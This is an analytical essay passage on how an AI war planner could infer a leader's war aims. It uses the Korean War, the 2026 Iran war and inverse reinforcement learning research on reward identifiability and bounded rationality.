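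A planner could keep up with a leader whose values stayed fixed, but the bargaining account assumes that v is constant without proving it. An analyst who can adjust the odds, costs, trust and the leader's personal risk can make almost any change in demands fit a fixed v. Goemans and Reiter guard against this by checking historical records for what leaders believed at the time. Without such records, the claim that only beliefs changed is very hard to refute.

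### Korea, 1950 to 1951

American aims in Korea expanded and then shrank within a year. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and four days later the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said that the United States was acting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion and re-establish peace. On 15 September US forces landed at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army soon collapsed. On 7 October the United Nations General Assembly, with American support, called for a unified, independent and democratic Korea. By then US troops were crossing the 38th parallel, which had divided North and South before the war.

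In late November a large Chinese offensive drove them back, and Seoul fell again in January 1951. By May the front had steadied near the parallel, and President Harry Truman approved a new policy paper, NSC 48/5. Under this policy, the United States would pursue a unified Korea by political means, as an ultimate objective. To settle the fighting, the policy required at least an armistice and South Korean authority up to a line at or north of the parallel.

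On the bargaining account, the Inchon landing gave the United States the option of unifying Korea by force, and China's entry into the war removed it. The United States had supported Korean unification in principle for years before the war. Some officials were arguing for an advance into the North in July, and on 11 September, four days before the landing, Truman approved a plan that allowed one if neither Soviet nor Chinese forces intervened. Reiter adds that a surviving North Korean government could have attacked again, which gave reason to doubt any settlement that left it in place. China's entry then made success less likely and raised both the expected losses and the risk of a wider war. NSC 48/5 lists the outcome the United States wanted separately from the minimum terms it would accept.

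But supporting unification in diplomatic documents is different from being willing to lose soldiers for it. Truman's advisers disagreed during the summer about going north, and George Kennan, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, opposed it. Truman himself may have had no settled view until victory looked close. If so, he adopted the aim only when Inchon made it achievable. NSC 48/5 can't rule this out, because its drafters were writing after a retreat and had good reason to describe an abandoned aim as a postponed one.

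Holding prisoners also led the American side to make a demand that nobody had gone to war over in June 1950. In 1952 it insisted that no prisoner should be sent home against his will, and the dispute helped delay the armistice until July 1953. Truman's objection to forcing people back under communist rule could well have been an old value that had not come up earlier in the war.

### Losses and politics at home

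Heavy losses can raise or lower a government's demands, and it is often unclear why. In the formula, c covers only the costs still to come. Neither settling nor fighting on can undo the deaths a leader's army has already suffered, so by this reasoning they should not affect her terms. They may still change her beliefs, if she learns from them that the enemy is stronger than she thought, or her options, if she has too few troops left for another offensive. But they may also change her values, if she comes to hate the enemy more or feels that only a large victory would justify the deaths. The loan experiment on politicians provided little evidence of how common it is for leaders to chase past losses.

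Domestic politics usually affects war aims by changing what a leader stands to lose by fighting on. If voters turn against a war, each further month does more damage to her chances of staying in office. She may then demand less, even though she cares about the war and her job exactly as much as before. When a new leader takes over, another person's values shape the war aims. Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman six months before the Korean armistice, and an AI planner that had learned Truman's values would have had to start again with Eisenhower's.

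### What American leaders said they wanted from Iran

The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, has left a long public record of changing aims. NDTV's *How Trump's Stated Reasons, Goals And Timeline For Iran War Have Shifted* and *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time*, an NPR report on KIOS, cover the first weeks. Axios's *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) continues to August. HotNews' *Cum și-a redus administrația Trump pretențiile față de Iran* relays pairs of quotations that CBS News set side by side in June. The table draws on these four reports and gives President Trump's own statements, except where it describes a joint agreement.

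| Aim | Early statement | Later position | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Regime change** | 28 February: Iranians should take over their government | 13 March: this is a big hurdle for people without weapons. 16 June: regime change never interested him | NDTV, HotNews |
| **Unconditional surrender** | 6 March: no deal without it | 13 March: Iran need not say that it has surrendered. 17 June: the two countries sign a memorandum and plan 60 days of talks | KIOS, Scribner |
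| **Missiles** | 28 February: destroy them and raze the industry that makes them | 17 June: it would be a little unfair for Iran to have none | NDTV, HotNews |
| **Nuclear programme** | 27 February: no enrichment of uranium. 28 February: no nuclear weapon | 14 June: Iran may enrich limited amounts for non-military use. Late August: still no weapon | HotNews, NDTV, Scribner |
| **Strait of Hormuz** | 2 March: absent from his four objectives. 3 March: the United States will ensure the free flow of energy | April: reopening is a condition for ending the fighting. 17 June: the memorandum provides for it | Scribner, KIOS |

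The Wall Street Journal did its own review of Trump's statements just after the June memorandum and concluded that he had dropped or shifted some key objectives but had been more consistent about the nuclear programme. The Hindustan Times reprinted the article.

The decision to attack Iran, like the American advance into North Korea, came partly from a new opportunity. According to Hindustan Times' *The Warnings That Came Before a War Now Reaching the Six-Month Mark*, senior aides and Israel's prime minister told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades. Vice President JD Vance wanted to try negotiation first, but officials said that Pentagon presentations of "decisive" options eventually swayed the president. Trump may have long wanted to end Iran's nuclear programme and welcomed the opportunity, but the account also fits a preference for war that formed during the briefings, as the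 experiments on choice would suggest.

Many of the later changes went in the direction the bargaining account predicts. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and within a week Trump was demanding unconditional surrender and talking about the selection of new leaders. Iran installed Khamenei's son instead and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Trump soon softened his terms. In June he said he had agreed to the memorandum to avert an economic collapse. In the formula's terms, his chance of getting everything he had asked for had probably fallen, and the cost of continuing had risen.

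The memorandum did not last, and on 8 July Trump said that he no longer wanted to deal with the Iranians. Vance later complained that the Iranians had almost immediately broken a signed promise to stop shooting at commercial ships (Talking Points Memo, *White House Iran War Denialism Reaches Absurd New Level in Briefing*). If Trump believed this too, he would have trusted any agreement less and had less reason to negotiate, even if his values had not changed.

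American losses had also grown. By late August, the Hindustan Times article on the prewar warnings put the American toll at 18 dead and 756 wounded, and the war had shrunk stocks of munitions. Trump had by then turned to a blockade and sanctions. Arab News' *Low oil prices are top US goal in Iran conflict* mentions American press reports that he faced the rapid depletion of some missiles and drones. This depletion changed his options, which could explain the move to economic pressure even if what he wanted from the war stayed the same.

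This fits well, but wars bring both good and bad news nearly every week, so anyone looking back can find an event to match each change. The first weeks are a harder test, since Trump's officials disagreed about the aims before there was much news to respond to. *JD Vance and the Trump team keep moving the goalposts on Iran*, Blake's August analysis for CNN, describes a list of absolutist goals that had shifted and shrunk. The Spanish edition, WTOP News' *J. D. Vance y el equipo de Trump siguen cambiando las reglas* (2026), recalls that officials in March often named four objectives, but which four depended on who was speaking. Some officials included Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and some left out its missile infrastructure or its air force. It seemed to Blake that the administration was testing the list as it went along.

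The differences between officials' stated aims are some of the best evidence in this record that aims were made up during the war. But the officials may have been speaking without coordinating, each giving a short version of a longer list. Differences between speakers don't show that any one of them changed his mind.

### A constant aim with changing terms

NPR, the Wall Street Journal and Axios all found that Trump was most consistent about denying Iran a nuclear weapon, but what he would accept as meeting that aim changed a good deal. On the eve of the war he wanted no enrichment. By mid-June he would allow some for non-military purposes, while also asking for a suspension of 15 to 20 years. In April he said the United States would get all of Iran's nuclear material. Two months later he said there was no hurry, because American cameras in space were watching the site and the material was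 under a collapsed mountain. According to CNN's analysis, he also said Iran was already denuclearised.

A leader with a fixed aim and worsening odds would behave much like this. She would still want the weapon ruled out but accept a weaker guarantee. Yet "no nuclear weapon" is broad enough that a leader could keep using the phrase even if she came to care less about the aim. Iran had always denied wanting a weapon, and in the June memorandum it repeated that it would not acquire or develop one. Trump could have claimed success then, with the hard questions about inspections and stockpiles still open. A planner that recorded only the headline aim could not determine whether a deal with limited enrichment was a success or a failure.

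Officials also disagreed in public about how stopping an Iranian bomb ranked against the price of fuel. On 13 August Vance told Fox News that keeping oil and gas cheap for Americans was goal number one and stopping an Iranian bomb was goal number two. The next day the White House press secretary said that the two goals were equally important to the president. On 17 August Trump wrote in a post that the number one goal "is, and always will be" to keep Iran from having a nuclear weapon. The Tribune's *Iran cannot have, in any way, shape, or form, a Nuclear Weapon* gives the post in full.

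ABC News' *Trump contradicts Vance, says nukes, not oil prices, No. 1 priority* (2026) reports that a White House official denied any contradiction, pointing out that Vance had mentioned the nuclear aim before energy prices earlier in the same interview. So Vance listed the two aims in different orders within minutes. He may have had no firm ranking, or he may not have meant the earlier list as a ranking.

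"Number one" can also mean either the outcome a leader values most or the one she should work on next. Suppose a president values a permanent end to Iran's nuclear programme at 100 and an open strait at 30. Another month of military pressure would raise the chance of ending the programme from 30 to 35 per cent, and the chance of opening the strait from 20 to 80 per cent. The expected gain is 100 × 0.05 = 5 for the nuclear aim and 30 × 0.6 = 18 for the strait. She should spend the month on the strait, although she values the nuclear aim more than three times as highly. Vance and Trump could both have been right if they used the phrase in different senses, and so could officials in any war who appear to rank its aims differently.

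The reports of private discussions fit this possibility. The Hindustan Times account of the prewar warnings says the deadlock had led Trump to consider declaring victory if the strait opened, even without a nuclear deal. A leader may leave her most valued aim out of her minimum terms if she thinks more fighting would do little to achieve it. Equally, Trump may have cared less about the nuclear aim than he said.

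### An old value or a new aim in the Strait of Hormuz

Ships used the Strait of Hormuz freely before the war. Six months later, reopening it had become one of the main American goals, according to *From nukes to Hormuz*, an Associated Press review in the Times of Israel. The United States adopted this goal because of a problem Iran had created during the war.

On one reading, the underlying value was there from the start. Trump presumably preferred an open strait to a closed one in February, but leaders rarely list something as an aim while they already have it. Suppose his values included a term such as

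w × (strait open),

where w is the weight he gave it. As long as every option seemed to leave the strait open, this term added the same amount to each and made no difference to the ranking. When Iran closed the strait, the options began to differ on it, and w started to matter. Trump promised to keep energy flowing only three days after the war began, which suggests that he did not need months to discover that he cared. His explanation for signing the memorandum, that he wanted to avert an economic collapse, points the same way.

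He said the opposite in May. When a reporter asked how much Americans' finances were motivating him to make a deal, he answered "not even a little bit" and said he thought only about the nuclear weapon. His later remarks also went beyond putting things back as they were. The Associated Press notes that he sometimes suggested the strait would become American territory, and that the United States might charge passing ships a toll. Control of the strait would be a new aim, and an old wish for cheap oil does not explain it very well. But he may have been trying to frighten Iran as a bargaining tactic, in which case his words are a poor guide to what he wanted.

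Trump's behavior once shipping is safe should help to separate the two readings. If he wanted only the prewar situation back, his interest in controlling the strait should fade. If he had come to want control for its own sake, he should hold on to it even when it no longer affects the price of oil. The record to November doesn't allow a clear test. US forces had brought Gulf oil shipments back to prewar highs, but attacks on ships then reached a record in October, according to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?*.

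An AI war planner would also need a baseline for valuing an open strait. Reopening the strait is a major gain compared with August, when it was largely closed, but as CNN's analysis points out, it is no gain compared with February. A system that used the August baseline could score a campaign highly for undoing part of the damage that the war had caused. That baseline may still be the right one for choosing a plan in August, since nobody can choose to return to February, but it would be a bad one for judging whether the war was worth starting.

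### After the November elections

Trump's party lost heavily in the midterm elections on 3 November, and he and Vance both blamed the war, at least in part. Fuel prices were already a political problem in August, when petrol cost over a dollar a gallon more than at the start of the war. If the election had been the main thing holding Trump back, he should have become more willing to fight once it was over, and he had hinted at renewed attacks after the vote.

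He did the reverse, at least at first. On 8 November he told CNN that new strikes were highly unlikely to be necessary, though that depended on Iran signing "a very strong agreement". A day later, The New Arab reports, he described the war as "effectively over" in military terms and said that the United States was keeping the status quo. By 12 November he was saying that he didn't need a deal, because the United States had Iran's money and "we've got their Strait" (quoted in Uniyal, 2026, *'We Don’t Need a Deal With Iran'*, a post on a conservative website).

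In an interview that same day he said he would not hesitate to strike again. Arutz Sheva's *ואנס מכחיש מתיחות עם טראמפ סביב המלחמה באיראן*, an Israeli report from the following week, quotes his argument that things were going well and that he would act if that changed. It also cites a Reuters story, based on three people familiar with the discussions, that he was considering holding off as long as Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen avoided further provocations. Vance, who denied any rift with the president, said the United States had already destroyed Iran's nuclear programme and Trump could simply declare the job finished.

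The bargaining account can explain why the president stopped asking for an agreement. If he thought the blockade was already giving him most of what he could get, a signed deal would add little, especially with a government he did not trust. He may also have learned from the elections that the war was hurting his party more than he had realised. But improvisation would explain the change just as well. He went from wanting a strong agreement to needing none within a fortnight, and nothing in the public record shows a matching change in his estimate of the odds.

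Trump's statements are harder to interpret because he was speaking to Iran, voters and oil markets, often in the same sentence. He posted about the number one goal in August, about eight minutes after a Fox News presenter had called for more clarity about American objectives. The timing suggests he was responding to the presenter, although the content matched what he had been saying for months. The word "war" also had legal consequences. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces or get approval from Congress within 60 days of the start of a conflict. Talking Points Memo argues that the White House changed its wording and used temporary ceasefires to avoid that deadline, so an announcement that the fighting was over could have served a purpose unrelated to Trump's aims.

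To tell whether Trump's demands changed because his values changed or because his beliefs did, an observer would need to know what he thought his chances were before each change and what losses he expected from more fighting. Historians found some of this information for Korea in government papers that became public decades later. A planner inside the government could have it sooner if the president forms such estimates and somebody writes them down. Trump may not form them, since he told Fox News in March that the war would end "when I feel it in my bones".

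## What choices alone can show about aims

A leader leaves a record of what she ordered, refused and signed, even if she never estimates her chances. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a record to estimate her reward function. Most research on when this can work is about identifiability, the question of what would still be uncertain to an observer with unlimited data.

### The formal problem

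The usual model of the leader's position is a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations s (the enemy holds the river and reserves are low), a set of actions a (attack, wait, offer talks) and a probability p(s′|s, a) that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the value to her of each action in each situation. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward next month counts compared with the same reward now. Her total is

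R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and a perfectly rational leader acts to make the expected total as large as possible.

Her policy π consists of what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise. A decision rule d turns her reward function into that policy:

π = d(R).

The analyst has to infer R from π, or more realistically from a few of the choices it contains, without knowing d. This is like trying to identify the first of two numbers when you know only that their product is 12.

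The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, assumed that the agent was perfectly rational, which fixes d. Even then, many reward functions fit the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem about which ones fit. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the observed policy afterwards. A reward function fits if, in every situation, the action the agent takes has a Q at least as high as any other action's. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every Q is then zero and no action is better than another.

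An analyst can rule out by hand the answer that a president at war is indifferent to everything, since nobody thinks that. Doubling every reward is harmless because it only changes the units. Adding the same amount to every reward often makes no difference either, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, limits this to cases where the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. The length of a war isn't fixed, so if rewards stop being counted when peace comes, adding 10 to the reward for every month of fighting makes a longer war look better.

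Confusing means with ends does more damage. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Suppose a president bombs an enemy railway in 90 per cent of weeks because this reduces attacks at the front. The method gives bombing a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.1 and leaving the line alone a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.3. Under the noisy-choice rule that analysts often use, these rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly. Then the enemy stockpiles so many shells at the front that bombing the railway no longer helps. The president would stop, but the estimated rewards still predict bombing nine weeks in ten, because they attach the value to the bombing itself.

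*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that this kind of ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity is harmless while the learned rewards are used in the environment they came from, but that nobody can guarantee the rewards will carry over to a new one. This seriously limits an AI war planner, which has to handle situations the leader has not yet faced.

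### Opposite aims behind the same behaviour

Ng and Russell assumed that the observer knows the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but they assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and so has nothing more to learn by watching.

A president might attack whenever her generals put the chance of success above 60 per cent, and otherwise wait. At least three combinations of decision rule and reward function produce exactly this behaviour.

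| Decision rule | Reward function | What it implies about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She is rational and does just what she wants |
| Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always acts against her own values |
| Attack above 60 per cent, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She has no aims and follows a rule |

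These combinations are artificial, but the reversal in the second row also works on realistic accounts. A historian might conclude that the president wants the lost province back and pursues it with some impatience and too much confidence. Reversing both parts gives a president who wants the province to stay lost and whose decision rule works against her wishes, with the same impatience and overconfidence. Both accounts predict the same orders in every situation and every war. More generally, for any reward function, some decision rule would produce the observed behaviour.

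A system that acted on the wrong account of a leader's aims could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then every policy the system could follow has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

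When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails to identify the true one.

Adding a short instruction to apply the decision rule to the reward function turns any pair that fits the behaviour into a description of that behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of that shortest description plus a brief instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever she does", so all three are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account probably has to be longer, because it must also record how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons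 to expect this extra length but offer it as a conjecture.

The conjecture may be wrong, since a few values and a couple of biases might be enough to explain a president's decisions briefly. But a program that computes her behaviour from them is also a short description of that behaviour, so the artificial explanations become shorter too. The realistic account could then be as short as the artificial ones, but never much shorter. The reversed account only adds two minus signs to the realistic one, so it is nearly as short whether or not the conjecture is true.

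The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account had the shortest code, but only if they already knew the true account. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

### What an analyst has to assume

People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and say that nobody could derive them from observation alone. One such assumption is that leaders usually try to get what they want, which is enough to rule out the president who secretly hopes to lose.

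That assumption is enough to infer the direction of her values, but estimating their strength requires more contentious assumptions. Suppose newspapers print photographs of children killed in an air strike, and the president cancels all strikes for two weeks before resuming them. From these same choices, an analyst who thinks the photographs reminded her of something she cares about should infer that she gives civilian deaths a high weight, while one who thinks they briefly distorted her judgment should infer a lower weight.

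People also disagree about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people differed on the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever builds an AI war planner has to settle such questions, and their decisions will partly determine what the system presents as the president's own values.

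Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help reveal their aims. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The two motives give opposite rewards but lead to the same call. Anyone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner would know which motive she had.

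A president who pauses the bombing before peace talks is in a similar position. She may want peace and think the pause will persuade the enemy to negotiate, or she may want a bigger war and think the enemy's refusal will win public support for it. Minutes of the meeting might show which response she expected, but only if their words mean what they appear to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar difficulty about reading the steps of an algorithm.

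Their result still holds. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from it and proposes a practical workaround: collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known, then training a system to infer the rewards from the behaviour. For war, researchers might record former ministers playing war games where the organisers set the scoring. The system could then learn what a minister playing for territory tends to do, including the mistakes. But applying it to a president assumes that she turns values into decisions much as the players did, and her choices alone could not confirm that.

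### Strength and consistency

Suppose an analyst is willing to assume that the leader is noisily rational, as in the rule applied earlier to the choices between cameras. With a number β added for her consistency, the formula for two options a and b is

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(vₐ − v_b))),

where vₐ and v_b are the values of the options to her. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At zero she chooses at random, and as it rises she comes closer to always taking the better option.

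If she picks option a 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that β(vₐ − v_b) is about 1. The value gap could be 1 with a consistency of 1, or 10 with a consistency of 0.1. She may have a mild preference and act on it fairly steadily, or a strong preference and act on it erratically. More observations would make the estimate of 73 per cent more precise, but could not separate the value gap from the consistency.

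This does no harm if her consistency is the same in every decision, because a planner needs only the relative sizes of the gaps, but her consistency may well vary. Suppose she chooses one kind of air strike over another 88 per cent of the time and one peace proposal over another 73 per cent of the time. The product of her consistency and the gap is then 2 for the strikes and 1 for the peace proposals. An analyst who assumes equal consistency will conclude that the choice of strike matters twice as much to her as the choice of peace terms. But if her consistency is 1 for strikes, which she reviews every week, and 0.1 for unfamiliar peace terms, the gaps are 2 and 10, and the peace terms matter five times as much. The experiments on practice give some reason to expect her to be more consistent in familiar decisions.

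### Ten decisions

So far the observer has known the probabilities exactly. A historian has to estimate them from a handful of events. Suppose a leader faces ten comparable decisions about whether to escalate and does so in seven. The natural estimate of her preference for escalating, on the scale of the formula, is the log-odds

ln(7/3) = 0.85.

The standard error is √(1/7 + 1/3) = 0.69, so the 95 per cent interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.69, or about −0.5 to 2.2. This corresponds to escalating between 38 and 90 per cent of the time. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that she prefers escalation. Someone who decided by tossing a fair coin would have about a 17 per cent chance of escalating at least seven times in ten.

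If she kept escalating at the same rate, the analyst would need about 26 decisions before the interval excluded zero. Halving the width of such an interval takes four times as much data. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent and alike, but a leader's third escalation usually follows from her second, and by then the odds, the costs and the available forces have changed. Ten decisions in one war may therefore provide less information than ten separate choices would.

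The method works much better with plentiful data. According to Rawat and Rust, its largest published application used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to estimate how drivers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers make similar journeys repeatedly and aren't trying to mislead Google about their destinations.

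### Watching one leader in different conditions

Amin and Singh offer the most hopeful reply to the problem of many solutions. If an agent's behavior in one environment fits several reward functions, the observer can watch the same agent in other environments. Suppose a president's army takes oil fields on its way straight to the enemy capital. She may want the oil, or the fields may simply have been on the route. If the oil lay in another direction and she sent troops there too, the observer would know that she valued it. If she gave up the capital for the oil once the capital became hard to reach, the observer would also learn something about how much she valued the oil.

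Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can set up any environment. The observer finds the agent's best and worst outcomes by offering choices between pairs, then offers a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose a president ranks victory best, defeat worst and a stalemate in between. If the president prefers the stalemate to a 50 per cent chance of victory, but would gamble on a 75 per cent chance, the next test is 62.5 per cent. Six such halvings locate the stalemate's value to within 2 per cent of the distance from defeat to victory. One environment can test many outcomes at once, so the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of outcomes and ε is the permitted error.

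The proof assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, but the tests resemble the gambles on which people in the casino contradicted themselves. Nor can anyone arrange a series of wars to suit an analyst. Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for an observer to have so much control, and they go on to study one who must pick from a limited set of environments. They simulated agents in mazes where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method using a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points. Using a series of mazes, chosen to be as informative as possible, proved effective.

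Wars sometimes change the environment in which a leader makes decisions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify an agent's rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. China's entry into the Korean War changed what an American advance was likely to achieve, but Truman's decisions before and after it are not enough to apply the proof. The proof requires his policy in both environments, meaning what he would have done in every situation, and the record shows only what he did in the situations that arose. It also requires that his values stayed the same, which is the point in dispute.

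Unlike a historian, an AI war planner drafts the options, so it could include some just to see how the president responds. That would turn decisions about real operations into experiments on her. The options offered might also shape the preference they were meant to reveal.

Economists often avoid this problem by fixing the value of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers set the value of giving up on the story at zero and measured everything else relative to that. Unlike a reader who is done with a story once she gives up on it, a leader who stops fighting has to live with the settlement, and how much she values it is one of the main things the analyst wants to find out.

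Even a perfect series of environments would not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. In every environment, a president who wants to lose but always acts against her own wishes behaves like one who wants to win. Amin and Singh can ignore this case because they assume that the agent is rational, which is itself a normative assumption.

### When irrationality helps

A leader's aims may be easier to infer when the leader is not perfectly rational. Chan and colleagues found that irrational choices often reveal more about aims than perfectly rational ones do. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic. When the driver planned well ahead, it merged in much the same way whether or not it cared about speed. When it planned only a short way ahead, it drove off the road to overtake if it strongly valued speed. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of an observer's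 uncertainty about which of four reward functions the driver had, while watching the most far-sighted one removed almost none.

Something similar could happen in war. Suppose a town controls the roads to both the coal mines in the north and the port in the south. A far-sighted president might besiege the town first whether she wanted the mines or the port, while a short-sighted one would march straight for whichever she wanted.

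Chan and colleagues tested several biases in small random problems. They found that, given enough data, almost every bias could, at some strength, make choices reveal more about aims than perfectly rational choices would. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. This makes the finding less useful for studying politicians, because the clearest bias in experiments on them concerned gains and losses.

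The benefit also depends on knowing which bias the person has. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated people's systematic biases as random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Suppose a president accepts a ceasefire that returns half of a province because she never thinks beyond the next election. An analyst who assumes that she weighed the long term will conclude that the other half means little to her. A limit on her options that the analyst didn't know about would be similarly misleading.

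An observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength usually did much better than one who treated the person's mistakes as random. This is encouraging because biographers can often tell that a leader was impatient or overconfident, even if they can't measure how much. But all the people in these tests were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers can't check an estimate of a real person's reward function against the true one, because they have no access to it.

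### Small errors in the assumed decision rule

Skalse and Abate studied how much the assumed decision rule can differ from the real one before the estimated rewards become badly wrong. The standard rules are robust to some kinds of error, but even a mild mistake about the discount factor or the likely results of actions can make the estimates very inaccurate.

A small error about a leader's discount factor, γ, can cause a large error about her aims. Suppose a president will accept losses of up to 100 to secure a border permanently. A benefit of v every month is worth v/(1 − γ) in total. If she discounts the future by 1 per cent a month (γ = 0.99), her choice implies that a secure border is worth 1 a month to her. If she discounts it by 5 per cent (γ = 0.95), the same choice implies 5. An analyst who assumed 0.95 when the true figure was 0.99 would overestimate the monthly value she places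 on the border by a factor of five.

The other sensitive assumption is about her beliefs. Analysts often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. It is especially awkward in war, because two sides that disagree about who would win can't both be right.

Researchers can sometimes infer people's beliefs if they already know their values. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win each game, so their choice of serves revealed what they thought would work. A war leader's values and beliefs are both unknown. By Rawat and Rust's count, complete knowledge of a policy with 10 situations and 3 actions supplies 20 numbers, but describing the values, beliefs and discount factor behind it takes 321. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*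 (2025) extends the study of this ambiguity from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world.

An estimate of an agent's aims may give no sign that it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes it much simpler to estimate a reward function from choices, but notes that if the model of how the agent decides is wrong, the result is still a well-defined reward function, which may not be the agent's own.

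Rawat and Rust report work showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so a planner doesn't always need to identify a single one. It could rank plans under all the reward functions it can't rule out and make a recommendation only where the rankings agree. It would first need to assume that the president tries to get what she wants, because otherwise it would also have to consider the reversed reward functions, which would reverse every ranking. If it also assumed that she would rather lose fewer soldiers, it could safely rank taking a town with 1,000 expected losses above taking the same town, in the same time, with 3,000. It could not determine whether she would accept 1,000 losses to take the town unless her past choices had already narrowed the range of losses she would accept for it.

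## Telling what a leader wanted from what a leader was able to do

A president who halts her army at a river may want nothing on the far side, or she may want everything there but be unable to cross. She would give the same order in either case. Even an analyst who assumes that she always takes the best option available has to separate what she wanted from the constraints on her options.

### Three leaders who give the same order

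In an invented example, a president, a prime minister and a chancellor are each fighting to recover a lost province. Each can hold the current line, escalate gradually or wage full war. Their staffs have scored every option for military value and political damage, such as lost votes, strikes and quarrels with allies.

| | Hold | Escalate gradually | Full war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Military value** | 2 | 5 | 9 |
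| **Political cost** | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| **President's score** | 2 | 5 | Not available |
| **Prime minister's score** | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| **Chancellor's score** | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The president cares only about military value, but her parliament will block any option that rates above 5 for political damage. Full war rates 10, so she chooses whichever of the other two options has more military value.

The prime minister has no such limit, but he subtracts 0.8 for each unit of political cost. Holding is worth 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 to him, gradual escalation is worth 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8, and full war is worth 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1.

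The chancellor has no limit either and ignores political cost. She thinks a full war would leave the province in ruins, so she values it at 3, whatever her generals say.

All three leaders order gradual escalation. If they faced the same options every month for ten years, each would give that order 120 times, and the analyst would know no more about their reasons than after the first month.

A change in circumstances would tell them apart. If parliament drops its limit, the president moves to full war, because 9 is more than 5. The other two carry on as before, since the limit never affected them. If instead the limit stays but the political cost of full war falls from 10 to 5 because allies drop their opposition, the president can order it. The prime minister orders it too, because he now scores it at 9 − 0.8 × 5 = 5, well above 1.8. The chancellor still values it at 3 and keeps escalating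 gradually.

If the cost fell by less, to 7, the president and the prime minister would act differently. Full war would be worth 9 − 5.6 = 3.4 to him and he would order it, but her parliament would still block it.

Real events usually change more than one thing at once. An enemy raid on the capital might persuade parliament to drop its limit, make full war more popular and make the chancellor angry enough to value it at 9. All three leaders would then go to full war, and the analyst would still not know why each had held back.

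### When a cap and a price differ

The president has a cap on cost, while the prime minister gives cost a weight when scoring the options. Many caps and weights would have produced the same order. Any cap from 4 up to just below 10 leads to gradual escalation, and so does any weight between 2/3 and 1. If the weight is below 2/3, full war scores higher than gradual escalation, and if it is above 1, holding does.

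Researchers often replace a cap with a price on purpose, because the problem becomes easier to solve. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method. An agent that maximises its reward r while keeping its average cost c below a limit can be treated as one that maximises

r − λc,

where λ is a price chosen so that the agent respects the limit.

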